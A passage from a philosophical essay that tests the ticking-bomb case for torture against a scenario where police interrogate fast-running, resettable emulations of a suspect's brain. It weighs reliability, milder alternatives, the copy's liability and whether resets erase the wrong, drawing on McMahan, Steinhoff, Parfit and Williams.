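Real captives do not reason backwards like this, and pain may break someone who fully intended to hold out. The result also depends on how much the secret matters to the captive. The Australian car thief was protecting himself only from a criminal charge, which is not a strong reason to endure a beating. A man who has helped to plan the deaths of 1,000 people may care far more about keeping his secret.

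### What resets would change

Baliga and Ely did not consider copies, so we have to extend their model. A reset erases the copy's memory of a run, but the police still remember it. If one run produces a detail that turns out to be true, they know in every later run that the copy is worth questioning, and they will no longer take its silence as a sign of ignorance. That largely solves the problem of making the threat to continue credible. But it works only after a copy has revealed something. Until then, each silent run weakens the case for the next one, just as continued silence does with a human captive.

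Resets do not make the promise to stop easier to believe. The copy cannot remember the police keeping a promise, and if it understands its situation, it knows that they can start it again whatever they say. The police could try to convince the original before the scan, perhaps by showing him an automatic system that ends a run when a copy gives the right address. Every copy would then remember the demonstration but could not tell whether the police had since changed the system.

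Speed might help the police more. In the model, torture gets its value from periods when the interrogator cannot change his mind, and Baliga and Ely show that this value shrinks to zero as he reconsiders more and more often. If the copy runs a hundred times faster than real time, a supervisor who checks every six minutes leaves it alone with its interrogator for what it experiences as ten hours. If the interrogator is a program that will not stop early, the copy faces a much larger threat than a human officer could credibly make, and it might then prefer to give up even a secret it cares about a great deal. This is probably the best argument that copying makes torture more effective, but it requires the police to build an interrogator that carries on even when the copy plainly knows nothing, and to convince the copy that nobody will switch the interrogator off.

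Copying would also have simpler advantages. Abu Zubaydah's interrogation in August 2002 lasted 20 days, and a copy could go through one as long in less than five hours of clock time. The police could pause the copy while officers checked an address, so from its point of view they would catch a lie immediately. They could also use what they learned in one run to question the next copy, which would not know where they had learned it. CIA personnel often judged that confronting detainees with information the agency already had was the most effective way to get intelligence, and this need not involve pain.

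An interrogator who learns from run to run can also learn the wrong thing. If he keeps the approaches that get an address and drops the ones that get silence, after 20 runs he will be good at getting addresses, but not necessarily correct ones. He may also have started to suggest answers without noticing. The inquisitors knew the danger of leading questions and often avoided it by asking no questions.

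### One run and ten runs

An example can show how much the number of runs matters, though its figures have to be invented because no study supplies real ones. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the suspect knows where the bomb is. If he knows, a tortured copy has a 30% chance of naming the true place, a 30% chance of naming a false one, and a 40% chance of staying silent. If he doesn't know, the copy has a 50% chance of naming a false place and a 50% chance of staying silent.

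| Result of one run | Suspect knows | Suspect does not know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True place | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| False place | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Silence | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The copy names a place in 56% of cases and the right place in 18%. So when it names a place, the probability that the place is right is 0.18/0.56, or about 32%. The answer is also weak evidence that the suspect knows anything, since it raises the probability of that only from 60% to 64%.

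Suppose the police do ten runs, with a different approach each time, and treat the results as independent. If the suspect knows where the bomb is, there is a 97% chance that at least one copy names the true place. If he does not know, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one copy names some place anyway.

A defender of torture could still find some support in these figures. If the police could check every address in time, they would have about a 58% chance of finding the bomb with ten runs, compared with 18% with one. They might also be able to tell which address to try first. A copy that knew the location would name it in about three runs out of ten, so if the false addresses were different every time, any repeated address would be the true one.

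### When copies agree

But the runs are not independent, because every copy starts with the same mind. In the extreme case, every run would be identical. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether living the same life many times is worth more than living it once, and stipulates deterministic emulations, which always do the same thing given the same surroundings and inputs. Even events that seem random come from a fixed list shared by every emulation. If the police questioned such a copy 60 times in exactly the same way, they would get the same answer each time, and the chance of finding the bomb would still be 18%.

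Varying the questions would change the conversations, but every copy would still start with the suspect's plans and beliefs. If he had prepared a false address before his arrest, every copy would remember it and would probably give it when lying. In the example, the false address would then come up in about three of ten runs, as often as the truth. If an accomplice had moved the bomb without telling him, every copy that broke down and sincerely tried to help would send the police to the wrong building.

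Agreement between copies has a little value. If several of them name the same obscure warehouse, and no interrogator has mentioned it, they are probably remembering it rather than inventing it. The police would then know that the warehouse meant something to the suspect before the scan, but not whether he remembered it as the bomb's location or as a false location he had decided to give. Hassner's witnesses could corroborate one another because they were different people. To get that kind of corroboration, the police would need a second conspirator or evidence from outside the suspect's mind.

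It is unknown how many runs' worth of information ten varied runs would really give. With these figures, the chance of finding the bomb would be between 18% and 58% if the police could check every address.

### Time to check the answers

In practice they would have to send a team to check the addresses, and the team would work at normal speed while the copies ran 100 times faster. Ten runs would take up the first hour. If the team needs an hour for each address, it can check five before the bomb explodes. If it checks them in the order the copies gave them, it has about a 57% chance of finding the bomb, assuming again that the runs are independent and the false addresses all differ. If each check takes two hours, the team can complete only two, and the chance falls to 45%. Using the whole six hours for interrogation would not help, since 60 runs would produce an address about 34 times and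 the team could not check most of the addresses.

Each failed search should also make the police less confident that the suspect knows the address. A knowing copy gives a false address with probability 0.3 and an ignorant one with probability 0.5, so each wrong address multiplies the odds that he knows by 0.6. The probability drops from 60% to 47% after one wrong address and to about 10% after five. Silent runs in between would lower it further. This is Baliga and Ely's problem again, because the police would now be threatening to torture a copy that they believe is almost certainly ignorant. Searching the wrong addresses, whether they were lies or sincere mistakes, would also have kept the team from following any better lead that turned up during those hours.

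## Whether an interrogator would need to hurt the copy

Even if a tortured copy gave the right address in time, the no-alternative premise would be false if something milder would have worked. The police can talk to, bargain with and lie to a copy, as they can with a living captive, but they also control everything the copy sees and hears, how fast it runs and which saved state it starts from. They therefore have much more to try before they hurt anyone.

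### Reading the address from the scan

The mildest option is never to run the copy. If the scan contains the suspect's memory of the address, and analysts know how his brain stores addresses, they can read the address from the file. No one suffers because the copy never wakes up, and the police have no reason to torture any suspect who remembers where the bomb is.

A defender of torture can reply that a society might learn to run a copy of a brain long before it learns to read the memories in one. Technicians could copy a brain's structure without knowing which of its trillions of connections hold the address, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language she doesn't understand. Each brain may also store memories in its own way, so a method of reading them that worked on volunteers might fail on the suspect.

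The police might still be able to tell when the copy recognises something, which is much easier than reading a memory. They could show it photographs of buildings and watch for the response that a familiar place produces. If the city has 100,000 buildings and the copy sees each for two seconds, the whole set takes about 56 hours for the copy, or 33 minutes of clock time. The police could split the photographs between 20 runs, so that each took less than three hours for the copy.

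False alarms would be the main problem. If the test wrongly picked out 1% of the buildings, the police would have about 1,000 addresses and time to search five. The list would shrink to five only if the test went wrong no more than about once in 25,000 buildings. Repeating the test would not help much, because the copy would also recognise the suspect's old school and his dentist's office every time. The police could cross off places he had ordinary reasons to know, but he might have hidden the bomb in one of them.

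Some people would object that reading an address from a man's memory is a grave wrong even if he feels nothing. A scan that contains the address also contains his memories of illnesses, love affairs and whatever his friends have told him in confidence. Reading his memory is also worse than torture in one respect, because he cannot even try to stay silent.

But torture is also an attempt to take the secret against his will, and it adds severe suffering. We can compare the two wrongs by asking which treatment someone would choose if the police would learn the address either way. Nearly everyone would surely choose to have the memory read. A committed bomber might prefer torture if it gave him a chance of keeping the secret, but his reason would be to protect the plot, not that he found torture less bad.

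The invasion of privacy is a stronger objection to reading memories as a general policy than to doing it once in an emergency. Since the method would be painless and leave no marks, police forces would want to use it for burglaries too. A law could limit police to searching for one named fact and seal the rest of the scan, as a search warrant limits what officers may look for in a house. That limit would be hard to enforce, because an analyst looking for one address might have to go through many other memories to find it.

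### Patient interviewing

If nobody can read the memory, the police have to run the copy and talk to it. Many American interrogators use an accusatorial approach. In the best-known version, the Reid Method, the interrogator assumes that the suspect is guilty, isolates him and presses for a confession. The alternative is to build rapport by treating the suspect with respect, letting him talk and trying to understand why he might want to. *Torture and Institutional Design* (Knowles, 2020) reports that the Intelligence Science Board's 2006 study found no scientific evaluation supporting the accusatorial methods and recommended research into better ones.

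The Obama administration set up the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group in 2010 to do that research and to question important terrorism suspects without coercion. The group drew its staff from the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department. NHPR's *Detainee Interrogation Chief* (2016) quotes its director, Frazier Thompson, as saying that research showed that "rapport-based techniques elicit the most credible information". In Britain, the psychologist Laurence Alison and the counsellor Emily Alison studied more than 1,000 hours of police tapes from hundreds of interviews with terrorism suspects. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Science of Interrogation* (2017) says their work strengthens the case for non-coercive interviewing.

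Recordings of real interviews are much better evidence than laboratory games with students, but some of the apparent benefit of rapport may come from the suspect, since someone already inclined to talk is also easier to get on with. The recordings also don't show how often a hostile suspect reveals a secret that is still current within six hours. Abu Zubaydah gave the CIA plenty of intelligence before the coercion began, which suggests that patient questioning can get a lot out of a committed enemy, but it took weeks and he had no bomb to protect.

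In 2021, experts in policing, psychology and human rights published the Méndez Principles, named after Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture. The six principles set out non-coercive interviewing, combined with legal safeguards such as access to a lawyer, as a practical replacement for interrogations that use coercion to get confessions. If the copy ran at 100 times normal speed, a human lawyer could not follow the conversation. The police would have to either slow the copy down, losing most of the extra time, or provide an emulated lawyer.

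Over six years, the American group had about 50 staff and sent out interrogation teams about 34 times. The research it paid for led to more than 100 journal articles. But Knowles reports that the FBI, which housed the group, kept teaching the Reid Method. Thompson lost his job early in 2016 after clashing with the bureau's leaders. Under the first Trump administration, the group seems to have carried out no interrogations, its research funding shrank, and its first research director resigned in protest. It still exists formally, since the FBI (2026) listed it among the bureau's national security components in a March budget request.

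Knowles attributes the decline to the incentives of security agencies. An agency that misses an attack suffers badly, so its officers want methods that produce reports of threats, and coercion produces many, whether or not they are accurate. The police in the standard case would have the same incentives. A force that had neglected interviewing for years might sincerely report, with six hours left, that torture was its only option. The 1,000 people would be in just as much danger, so a utilitarian might have to accept torture at that point. But officials who bought equipment to run copies and never trained anyone to interview them would share the blame for what followed.

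A fast copy would give a patient interviewer more time, though not always enough. FBI agents began interviewing Saddam Hussein in February 2004 and held 20 formal interviews and five casual conversations with him over about five months. At 100 times normal speed, five months would take a day and a half. The police have time for at most 25 days of the copy's life, so they would need a machine six times faster to fit in five months. Adding more machines would not help, because trust has to build up within a single run.

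Resets would also let an interviewer start again if he offended the copy in the first ten minutes. By the tenth run, he would know which football team to mention and which subjects to avoid, and the copy would meet a stranger who seemed to understand it remarkably well. This is manipulative, and some people will find it creepy, but it is far less harmful than torture.

### Offers and consent

The police could also bargain with the copy. It may care about the original's sentence or about its family, and it may want to go on living somewhere pleasant, which the police could easily provide. But the copy cannot check whether they will keep their word, just as it cannot check a promise to stop torturing it. An offer to keep the copy running is also a threat if the police would otherwise delete it.

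The original is easier to bargain with than a copy, because he can have a lawyer and a signed agreement, and he can complain in public if the police break it. The police could find out which offer he would accept by trying a different one in each run of a copy. But a copy that accepted would give them the address, and they would no longer need to make the offer to the original. They would owe that copy what they had promised it, and they could very easily cheat it by resetting it.

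Some suspects might agree to the copying. In the Overcoming Bias post *Bits Of Secrets*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines two people who want to settle a question without revealing a secret. They put copies of their minds in a sealed box, where one copy explains the secret to the other. The second copy answers "yes" or "no", and the box is then erased, so the originals learn only that answer. Hanson suggests people could use such a box to prove to investigators that they are not hiding stolen goods.

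Any extra output could leak part of the secret. Hanson would therefore run every box for a standard time, because a conversation that ended early might be a clue. One copy might also threaten the other to get the answer it wanted, so Hanson adds an independent judge who can make the box return "void".

An innocent suspect could use a box like this to clear himself without exposing the rest of his private life. His copy would tell an officer's copy everything, and the box would report only whether he knew about the bomb. Offering the box might also help the police judge suspects who refuse it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, there is a 60% chance that the suspect knows where the bomb is. If 90% of suspects who don't know would agree to the box, but only 10% of those who do know would, a refusal raises that chance to 93%.

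Those percentages are invented, and innocent people may refuse for good reasons, such as hiding an unrelated crime or distrusting the police. If the police treated refusal as grounds for torture, nobody could agree freely. A box could also help a conspirator who had changed his mind about the bomb but wanted to protect his friends, because it could give the police only the address. It would not help with the captive in the ticking-bomb argument, who refuses to cooperate at all.

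Consent is also a problem because the original gives it before the copy exists. Commenters on Overcoming Bias disagreed about whether that consent would cover what happens to the copy. One argued that the copy, knowing that the original planned to have it erased, might come to see him as an enemy and value its own separate life. Another replied that the original could ask the copy first. That seems right, provided the copy can stop the erasure by saying no.

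### Deceiving the copy

A copy that refuses every offer might still reveal the address if it thought it no longer had a reason to hide it. The police could wake it in a simulated hospital, where a nurse tells it that a week has passed and the bomb has already gone off. A simulated lawyer could then ask where the bomb had been. Ordinary police tricks do not go this far, since no officer has ever been able to fake everything a suspect sees and hears.

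Deceiving the copy would get harder once people knew about emulation. A terrorist group could warn its members that anything they experience after an arrest may be a simulation. A member who believed this would tell nothing to a nurse, a lawyer or a friend who seemed to have rescued him. He would have to stay silent even if the rescue were real, which might cause the group serious problems, but the tactic could work for six hours.

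The best-known story about deceiving a copy is the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas". Joe Potter has killed his former fiancée's father and refuses to talk to the police, so they put a copy of him in a snowbound cabin. The copy believes he has spent five years there with a man called Matt, barely speaking to him. Matt is there to get a confession in exchange for his own freedom. As Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) recounts, Matt cooks Christmas lunch and wins Joe over with stories of his own misdeeds. Joe finally admits to the killing. He also admits that he left a little girl alone in the house, and that she went outside and froze to death.

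The interrogation of Joe's copy is plainly severe ill-treatment, even though nobody hits or threatens him and the method looks a bit like rapport-based interviewing. He spends years in isolation, and *The Constitutional Grey in Black Mirror's White Christmas* points out that Matt leads the copy to think the cabin is Hell and that he is there as a punishment. After he confesses, the police set the copy to live through 1,000 years a minute with the same Christmas song playing, although they have nothing left to ask him. If they left it running for ten hours overnight, he would live through 600,000 years.

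Earlier in the episode, Matt uses isolation more directly. He has to make a copy of a woman called Greta work as Greta's household assistant. When the copy refuses, he leaves her with nothing to do for what she experiences as six months, though only moments pass for him. She ends up desperate for any task.

The police in the standard case could not reproduce the cabin, since five years would take 18 days at their machine's speed. But they could keep a copy alone for 15 days of its own time in just over three and a half hours. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules for the treatment of prisoners ban solitary confinement for longer than 15 days. Knowles notes that the US Army's interrogation manual allows interrogators to use goggles and earmuffs to make a prisoner feel cut off from other people. To isolate a copy, a technician would only have to leave its sight and sound switched off.

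So a nonviolent method isn't necessarily milder than torture. The hospital trick might upset the copy for an hour, but convincing it that it is in Hell could hurt it as much as physical pain would. If the only method that worked besides pain was leaving the copy in emptiness for months, the police would have found another form of torture, not the less harmful alternative the premise describes.

### When nothing milder would work

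The no-alternative premise could still be true despite these options. It would have to be the case that the police could run the suspect's brain quickly but could not read an address from it or tell reliably when it recognised a building. He would also have to see through every simulated scene and refuse every offer over as much as 25 days of skilled interviewing. Ordinary detective work, such as tracing his phone, would have to fail too.

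The suspect would also have to be someone who would give in to pain. But a man with the training and commitment to resist everything else has probably prepared for torture as well, perhaps by having a false address ready to give. So the better the evidence that nothing milder will work on him, the more reason there is to doubt that torture will.

The earlier estimate that torture would save 200 lives on average was based on a 50% chance of torture working, whether or not gentler methods had failed. If torture works on only 20% of the people who resist every gentler method, and the other figures stay the same, the average falls to 80 lives. This would still be enough for a utilitarian who counts only lives and the copy's pain, but the case for torture would be much weaker.

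If the police have only one machine, they must run the copies one at a time. Each hour of patient interviewing then leaves an hour less for torture, which gives them an excuse to skip the interviewing. With several machines they lose nothing by being patient, but they might be tempted to torture one copy while an interviewer talks to another, in case the interviewer fails. If both copies then gave the right address, the police would learn that the torture had been unnecessary.

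## Whether the copy is answerable for what the suspect did

If every milder method has failed and only pain might make the copy talk in time, a utilitarian has only to compare the harms. Anyone who thinks it matters whom the police hurt must also ask what the copy has done. The suspect helped plant the bomb. The copy remembers helping, but it first woke up that afternoon and has never done anything outside a computer.

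McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, distinguishes being liable to harm from deserving to suffer. The liability premise is about the first. If a man deserves to suffer, his suffering is good in itself. McMahan does not accept that anyone can deserve torture. A man is liable to harm if he is responsible for a wrongful threat and harming him is a necessary and proportionate way to stop it. Harming him then does not violate his rights. His liability ends when somebody finds the bomb, though he is as guilty as before.

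### Torture as defence of others

Uwe Steinhoff, in *On the Ethics of Torture* (2013), bases his case for torture on the right to self-defence. *Legitimating Torture?* (Lang 2017) reconstructs his argument from four cases about a poisoner. In the first, a woman kills a man to stop him from poisoning her. In the second, he has already poisoned her, and she tortures him until he gives her the antidote. In the other two, someone else kills or tortures him on her behalf. Almost everyone accepts the first case. Steinhoff thinks we should then accept the rest, because the aim is the same, nothing else will save her, and brief torture is usually less bad for the poisoner than death. The last case has the same structure as the ticking bomb.

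This argument does not depend on thousands of potential victims or a good chance of success. Steinhoff would accept torture to save one kidnapped child. In *The Case for Dirty Harry and against Alan Dershowitz* (2006), he imagines a man under attack whose only weapon is a very poor gun. Only about one shot in a million stops the attacker in time, and almost all the others cause him terrible pain but take effect too late. Steinhoff sees no reason why the man should hold his fire for the attacker's sake. If he is right and the copy is liable, the 18% chance of getting the true address from one run in the earlier example would be far more than enough.

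A captive in handcuffs does not look much like an attacker, and Shue objects that such a captive is defenceless. Steinhoff replies that the laws of war let an army shell trenches from beyond the range of the enemy's guns, so being defenceless does not by itself protect anyone. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Phillip Montague, in which a doctor who wants a heart patient dead swallows the pacemaker the patient needs. The only way to recover it in time is an operation that will kill the doctor. The doctor is no longer doing anything to the patient, but one of them has to die and the doctor is to blame for that, so Montague thinks it should be the doctor.

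Another reply to Shue is that the captive's silence keeps the attack going. In *Torture Can Be Self-Defense* (2008), Steinhoff argues that the duty not to kill sometimes requires action. A driver has to keep steering, and a waiter has to keep hold of a hot dish while passing it over a customer. Likewise, a man who has set a bomb's timer has to see that someone stops it, which he can do by telling the police where it is. Shue had considered whether a captive can end the torture by talking, and answered that for a committed man this means betraying his cause and his friends, which is no real escape. That answer is good for a resistance fighter who is protecting innocent comrades, but much weaker for the bomber, because, as McMahan points out, the bomber only has to do what he ought to do anyway.

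Lang's own objection is that torture uses its victim. Someone who shoots an attacker removes a danger and would have been just as safe if the attacker had never turned up, but a torturer needs the captive to be there, awake and able to talk. Lang concludes that torturing the poisoner both removes a threat and exploits his presence, and that exploiting him needs a justification uncomfortably close to a justification for punishment. McMahan agrees that using people is generally harder to justify than stopping them, but he denies that this protects the guilty. If it did, a bomber would be liable to severe pain while planting the bomb but immune once he had hidden it.

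Kamm (2014), in *Summary of Ethics for Enemies*, asks whether it matters morally if we harm a wrongdoer while he is acting or only afterwards. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics for Enemies*, she suggests that torture may be hard to justify because of this timing and not because of anything peculiar to torture. The reviewer replies that the bomber's act is not over, because he has planted the bomb but only partly completed the longer action of killing people with it. By contrast, the reviewer says, the action is over for a contractor who plants the bomb without intending to kill anyone and later keeps quiet only because he fears his employer.

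Together these arguments make a fairly strong case that the original is liable, if the factual premises hold. The copy is the contractor's opposite, because it has the bomber's intention to kill but has never carried a bomb.

### Memory, character and body

Whether the copy planted the bomb depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke connected this question with blame in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to decide who should answer for an action. He held that someone who is conscious of having done something is the same person who did it. He compared punishing a man for something he was never conscious of doing to punishing one twin for what the other did. By Locke's test the copy did plant the bomb, because it remembers doing so.

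Locke could not rule out that one mind might seem to remember what another had done, and he trusted God not to allow such a mistake when someone's happiness or misery depended on it. A brain scanner would make it routine to transfer memories from one mind to another. The copy is certain that it carried the bomb, but an innocent stranger would be just as certain if technicians had written the same memory into his brain. Nobody should blame the stranger, so the memory alone cannot make the copy responsible.

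The copy, however, has much more than one memory. It also has the bomber's loyalties, his reasons for the attack and his wish to see it succeed. Derek Parfit, who developed the best-known modern version of Locke's view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave weight to all of these. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, gives the usual definition, on which two stages of a life are psychologically connected if they have similar beliefs, desires, memories and character, and if those of the later stage depend causally, in the right way, on those of the earlier one. Psychological continuity is a chain of such connections. If copying a brain counts as the right kind of cause, the copy is about as closely connected to the man who planted the bomb, when it wakes, as the man in the cell is.

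The copy and the man in the cell cannot both be identical to the bomber, because they would then be identical to each other, and one of them can be asleep while the other is talking. Parfit discussed a similar case, in which a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars but leaves the traveller alive. He concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter, rather than identity, and a person can have those relations with two successors at once.

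Parfit also thought guilt could fade as these connections weaken. In his example, a man of ninety who has won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit says the old man may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him to the youth. A copy could not use this excuse, because even after 25 days of its own time it would probably be more closely connected to the bomber than a prisoner ten years into his sentence is to who he was when he committed the crime.

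Other philosophers think that a person is a particular living body. On their view, the man in the cell planted the bomb, and the copy is new and has a detailed but false impression of its own past. Kent leaves the question open and compares it with fatherhood. Before genetics, it would have been reasonable to say that being a child's father required only that a man accept the role and the mother agree. DNA testing then made a further fact available, and many people care about it. Kent can imagine science finding a similar fact about persons, perhaps one that allows each of us only a single successor. Nobody has found one yet, so the police would have to decide without it in the six hours they have.

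The date of the scan may matter more than which theory is right. Suppose the suspect had a hospital brain scan in January, joined the plot in March and planted the bomb in June. A copy made from the January scan shares his childhood and most of his character, but no plausible theory makes it guilty of what he decided to do later. It also does not know where the bomb is, so the police would have no reason to torture it. It might even help them willingly, since it knows his friends and habits and could be horrified by what he went on to do.

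A copy from a scan taken in late May would be harder to judge, because it would know the address but remember only the planning. If responsibility follows memory and character, this copy is like an accomplice who chose the building and then went home, and it is probably liable. If responsibility follows the body, it has done nothing, and neither has a copy scanned after the arrest, as in the standard case, even though that copy remembers the whole crime.

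### The suspect or an innocent stranger

If the copy is the suspect, the liability premise holds as well as it did before, but police who torture the copy are torturing him and cannot claim to have spared him. Any objection to torturing the suspect in his cell applies equally to torturing the copy. The police could still prefer the copy because it is faster, but not because hurting it is less serious.

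If the copy is someone else, it is an innocent third party, like a terrorist's child whom the police torture to make the parent talk. McMahan supposes that torturing the child would break the terrorist much sooner and cause less suffering overall. An argument based only on the lesser evil might then require the police to torture the child, which McMahan thinks is clearly wrong. He adds that most people would permit even this if the stakes were high enough, for example if a city with more than a million children were at risk. The standard case involves only 1,000 people, and McMahan knows of no actual torture that such an argument would have justified.

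Unlike the child, the copy knows the address and could give it at any moment, which helps the police. Hurting the child works only because the parent loves it. If the police hurt the copy to put pressure on the original, the two cases would be much closer.

Defenders of copying want to say that the police never harm the suspect, so they have to treat the copy as someone else. But they also want to say that the copy is liable because of what the suspect did, which seems to require treating the copy as the suspect.

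### Responsibility without identity

One way to escape the dilemma is to deny that only the person who committed an act can be responsible for it, and Parfit's view suggests how this could work. Suppose a bomber has himself scanned in a way that destroys his body, and the resulting emulation boasts about the attack. Most people would probably want the emulation to stand trial. Now suppose the scan failed to destroy his body and he is still alive. Nothing about the emulation has changed, so it would be very odd if it became innocent because the bomber had survived. The bomber is surely not innocent either. Both seem responsible for the attack, although they are now two people.

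This argument will not convince someone who thinks that a person is a living body, because he would not put the emulation on trial. He would say that the bomber died and left behind a dangerous admirer who sincerely believes he is the bomber. On this view, we might have to lock the admirer up, but we could not blame him for the attack. Likewise, creditors can make claims on a dead man's estate, but nobody can send his heirs to prison for his crimes.

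If the argument works, it restores the liability premise almost completely for a copy made after the crime. But it does not explain why the copy should suffer instead of the original. McMahan's argument is about who should bear a harm that someone has to bear. Before the scan, the choice is between the people near the bomb and the man who planted it. The police then create another person to bear the harm in the bomber's place. If Montague's surgeons could duplicate the malicious doctor, along with the pacemaker he swallowed, they could cut open the duplicate and let the first doctor go home. The duplicate might be just as malicious, but the first doctor still seems the fairer choice.

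The police could reply that the original would not talk in time and that only a fast copy gives them a chance. Their reason for using the copy would then be its speed, and its share of the guilt would only remove an objection to hurting it.

### Liability for staying silent

The other way to hold the copy liable is to set aside the planting of the bomb and look at what the copy does after it wakes up. The police tell it that 1,000 people are about to die and ask for the address. It could answer in a few seconds, but it refuses. Perhaps that refusal makes it liable, whether or not it is the suspect.

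McMahan gives some support to both sides. In his 2008 article, he compares a poisoner who withholds the antidote with a stranger who happens to have the only dose and refuses to give it up. Killing the poisoner to get the antidote seems to him defensive, but killing the stranger does not, because the stranger did not start the threat. In his later chapter, however, he says that an accomplice who did not plant the bomb becomes responsible by refusing to say where it is. A copy that is not the suspect took no part in the plot, but it hardly resembles a stranger who learned the bomb's location by chance, because it wants the bomb to go off.

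The article *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* supports the idea that silence is enough for liability. It responds to Helen Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014), which holds that bystanders cannot be liable because they contribute nothing to the threat. In one example, a cart is rolling downhill towards a woman called Vicky. Abel, who had nothing to do with the cart, notices a button that would raise a fence and save her, but does not press it. The article argues that Abel, though not responsible for starting the threat, becomes responsible for its persistence and can therefore become liable.

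Frowe could answer that Abel causes nothing, because no physical process connects him to Vicky's injuries. But we normally accept that a doctor can cause a patient's death by failing to treat them. The article also describes a woman who removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, and she seems to be a cause of Vicky's injuries although she never touches the cart or Vicky. So a bystander probably can become liable by failing to act. It is much less clear that Abel's failure would justify torturing him if that were the only way to make him press the button.

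The article also links responsibility to how much someone would lose by preventing the harm. Nobody has to lose a leg to save another person from a bruised finger. If the copy gives the address, the plot will fail, which doesn't excuse silence, and its friends may lose their freedom, which is a weak excuse. But if the police end the run once they have the address, the copy may also lose its life by speaking, and few people think that a bystander has to die to save strangers. With 1,000 strangers at risk, more people might think so. The copy also has less to lose in the standard case, because the police will reset it within ten hours whatever it does. They could remove the excuse by offering to keep it running, if it believed them.

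Resets create another problem for this argument. If the copy is liable only because it refuses, it is innocent at the start of each run. The police may be confident that the copy in the sixtieth run will refuse, because the copies in the first 59 all did, but they cannot hold it responsible for a refusal it has not yet made. They would have to begin every run by asking for the address and giving the copy time to think. They could not plead that they were in too much of a hurry, because at 100 times normal speed the copy gets an hour to think in 36 seconds of clock time.

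Whether the copy is responsible for refusing to talk may also depend on how it got its values. The original became a bomber through years of his own choices. If the copy is someone else, it woke up with the same loyalties and hatreds because the police loaded them. Some philosophers think people are responsible for acting on their values only if they acquired those values in the right way, and they might compare the copy to a victim of brainwashing. Others ask only whether someone understands what he is doing and can respond to reasons, and the copy can do both. But even if the copy is responsible for refusing, the police share the responsibility, since they created a person they had good reason to think would refuse.

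Silence probably makes the copy somewhat liable, though less so than the man who planted the bomb. McMahan describes what he calls a combined justification for harming someone who is only partly liable. Suppose that the only way to prevent a disaster is to inflict 100 units of suffering on a man who is slightly responsible for it, and that he is liable to suffer 80 of them. Inflicting the other 20 could still be permissible as a lesser evil if the disaster were bad enough. If the silent copy were liable to suffer, say, 30 of the 100 units needed to make it talk, the police would have to justify the other 70 as they would justify hurting an innocent person.

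Saving 1,000 lives might justify those 70 units if torture were certain to work. But a lesser-evil argument must account for the odds of success, and torture may well fail on a copy that has resisted everything else. Steinhoff's gun example doesn't help justify this part of the harm, because the man who fires the gun is shooting at someone who is fully liable.

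## Whether erasing the experience removes the wrong

If torturing the copy did almost no harm, the police would hardly need to ask how guilty it is. They might claim exactly that, because they reset the copy after every run. Their argument would have three steps:

1. Torture is wrong largely because of what it leaves behind, such as injuries, nightmares and a lasting fear of other people.
2. A reset leaves the copy exactly as it was before the interrogation.
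3. Therefore, torture followed by a reset is only a small wrong.

If this is right, the proportion premise is easy to satisfy, because saving even one life would matter far more than a harm that has vanished. The claim about the reset is true of the copy, as long as the saved file is intact. Other people keep their memories, including the interrogator, the technicians, and the original if anyone tells him. But a defender can reply that their distress is small compared with 1,000 deaths. The argument therefore depends on its opening claim about why torture is wrong.

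### Pain, will and lasting damage

Torture is wrong most obviously because it hurts. Luban and Shue (2011), in *Mental Torture*, argue that "severe pain or suffering", the phrase at the centre of the UN definition, refers to what the victim experiences, and not to the method or the after-effects. A survivor may have flashbacks for years, which are good evidence that the torture was terrible and a further kind of suffering, but they are not what he felt at the time. Luban and Shue are criticising American law, which recognises mental torture only where there is "prolonged mental harm". They accuse its drafters of a "substitution trick" that puts causes and effects in the place of the experience. The reset argument makes the same substitution when it treats the absence of after-effects as the absence of a wrong.

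One of their examples is a parent who watches a child die in an accident that his own carelessness caused. Suppose he dies in his sleep that night. His death spares him later painful memories of the accident, but it doesn't make his evening any less terrible. A copy is in much the same position when the police end its run.

David Sussman gives a different explanation in *What's Wrong with Torture?* (2005). He argues that torture turns the victim's feelings against him, so that he feels both powerless and complicit in what is happening. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes the torturer's will as becoming "something like the source of all value in his victim's world". Miller, who wrote the entry, thinks this is true only of extreme cases. Breaking someone's will can also mean taking one decision away from him for a short time, as when police torture a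 thief until he tells them where he hid the stolen goods. A copy that gives up the address after ten hours has probably had its will broken in at least this smaller sense.

A reset returns the copy to its state before it betrayed its friends, but the police still have the address and can arrest them. If the police wake the copy again, it will be determined to protect a secret it has already given up.

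A reset can also take something from a copy that resists successfully. Miller mentions James Finch, an Australian criminal who told the police nothing however badly they beat him. Finch could at least know afterwards that he had held out. A copy that stays silent for ten hours loses that knowledge in the reset and has to start resisting again in the next run.

The reset removes lasting damage. According to Miller, some people who survive prolonged torture in prison can no longer hold down a job or live in a family, and this can happen whether or not their will broke. A copy restored from an undamaged file would have none of these problems. This is a benefit, but the interrogation would still have caused pain and loss of control before the reset.

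### Williams on the fear of torture

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams tests the feeling that pain we will forget is not worth worrying about by asking what we would fear. He imagines that a man who has him in his power says he will torture him tomorrow, and this frightens him. The man adds that he will first make Williams forget the warning. This doesn't comfort Williams, since people can suffer torture they were not expecting.

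The man then says that Williams will also have forgotten everything else he now remembers. Williams compares this to waking up after an accident in great pain and with total amnesia, and nobody would be relieved to hear that this was going to happen to him. Next the man promises him false memories. Williams says that people do go mad and believe they are George IV, and that learning this would happen to him as well would only add to the horror. Finally, the man explains that he will copy the false memories from another living person's brain, so they will fit that person's past. Williams thinks fear is still the right response.

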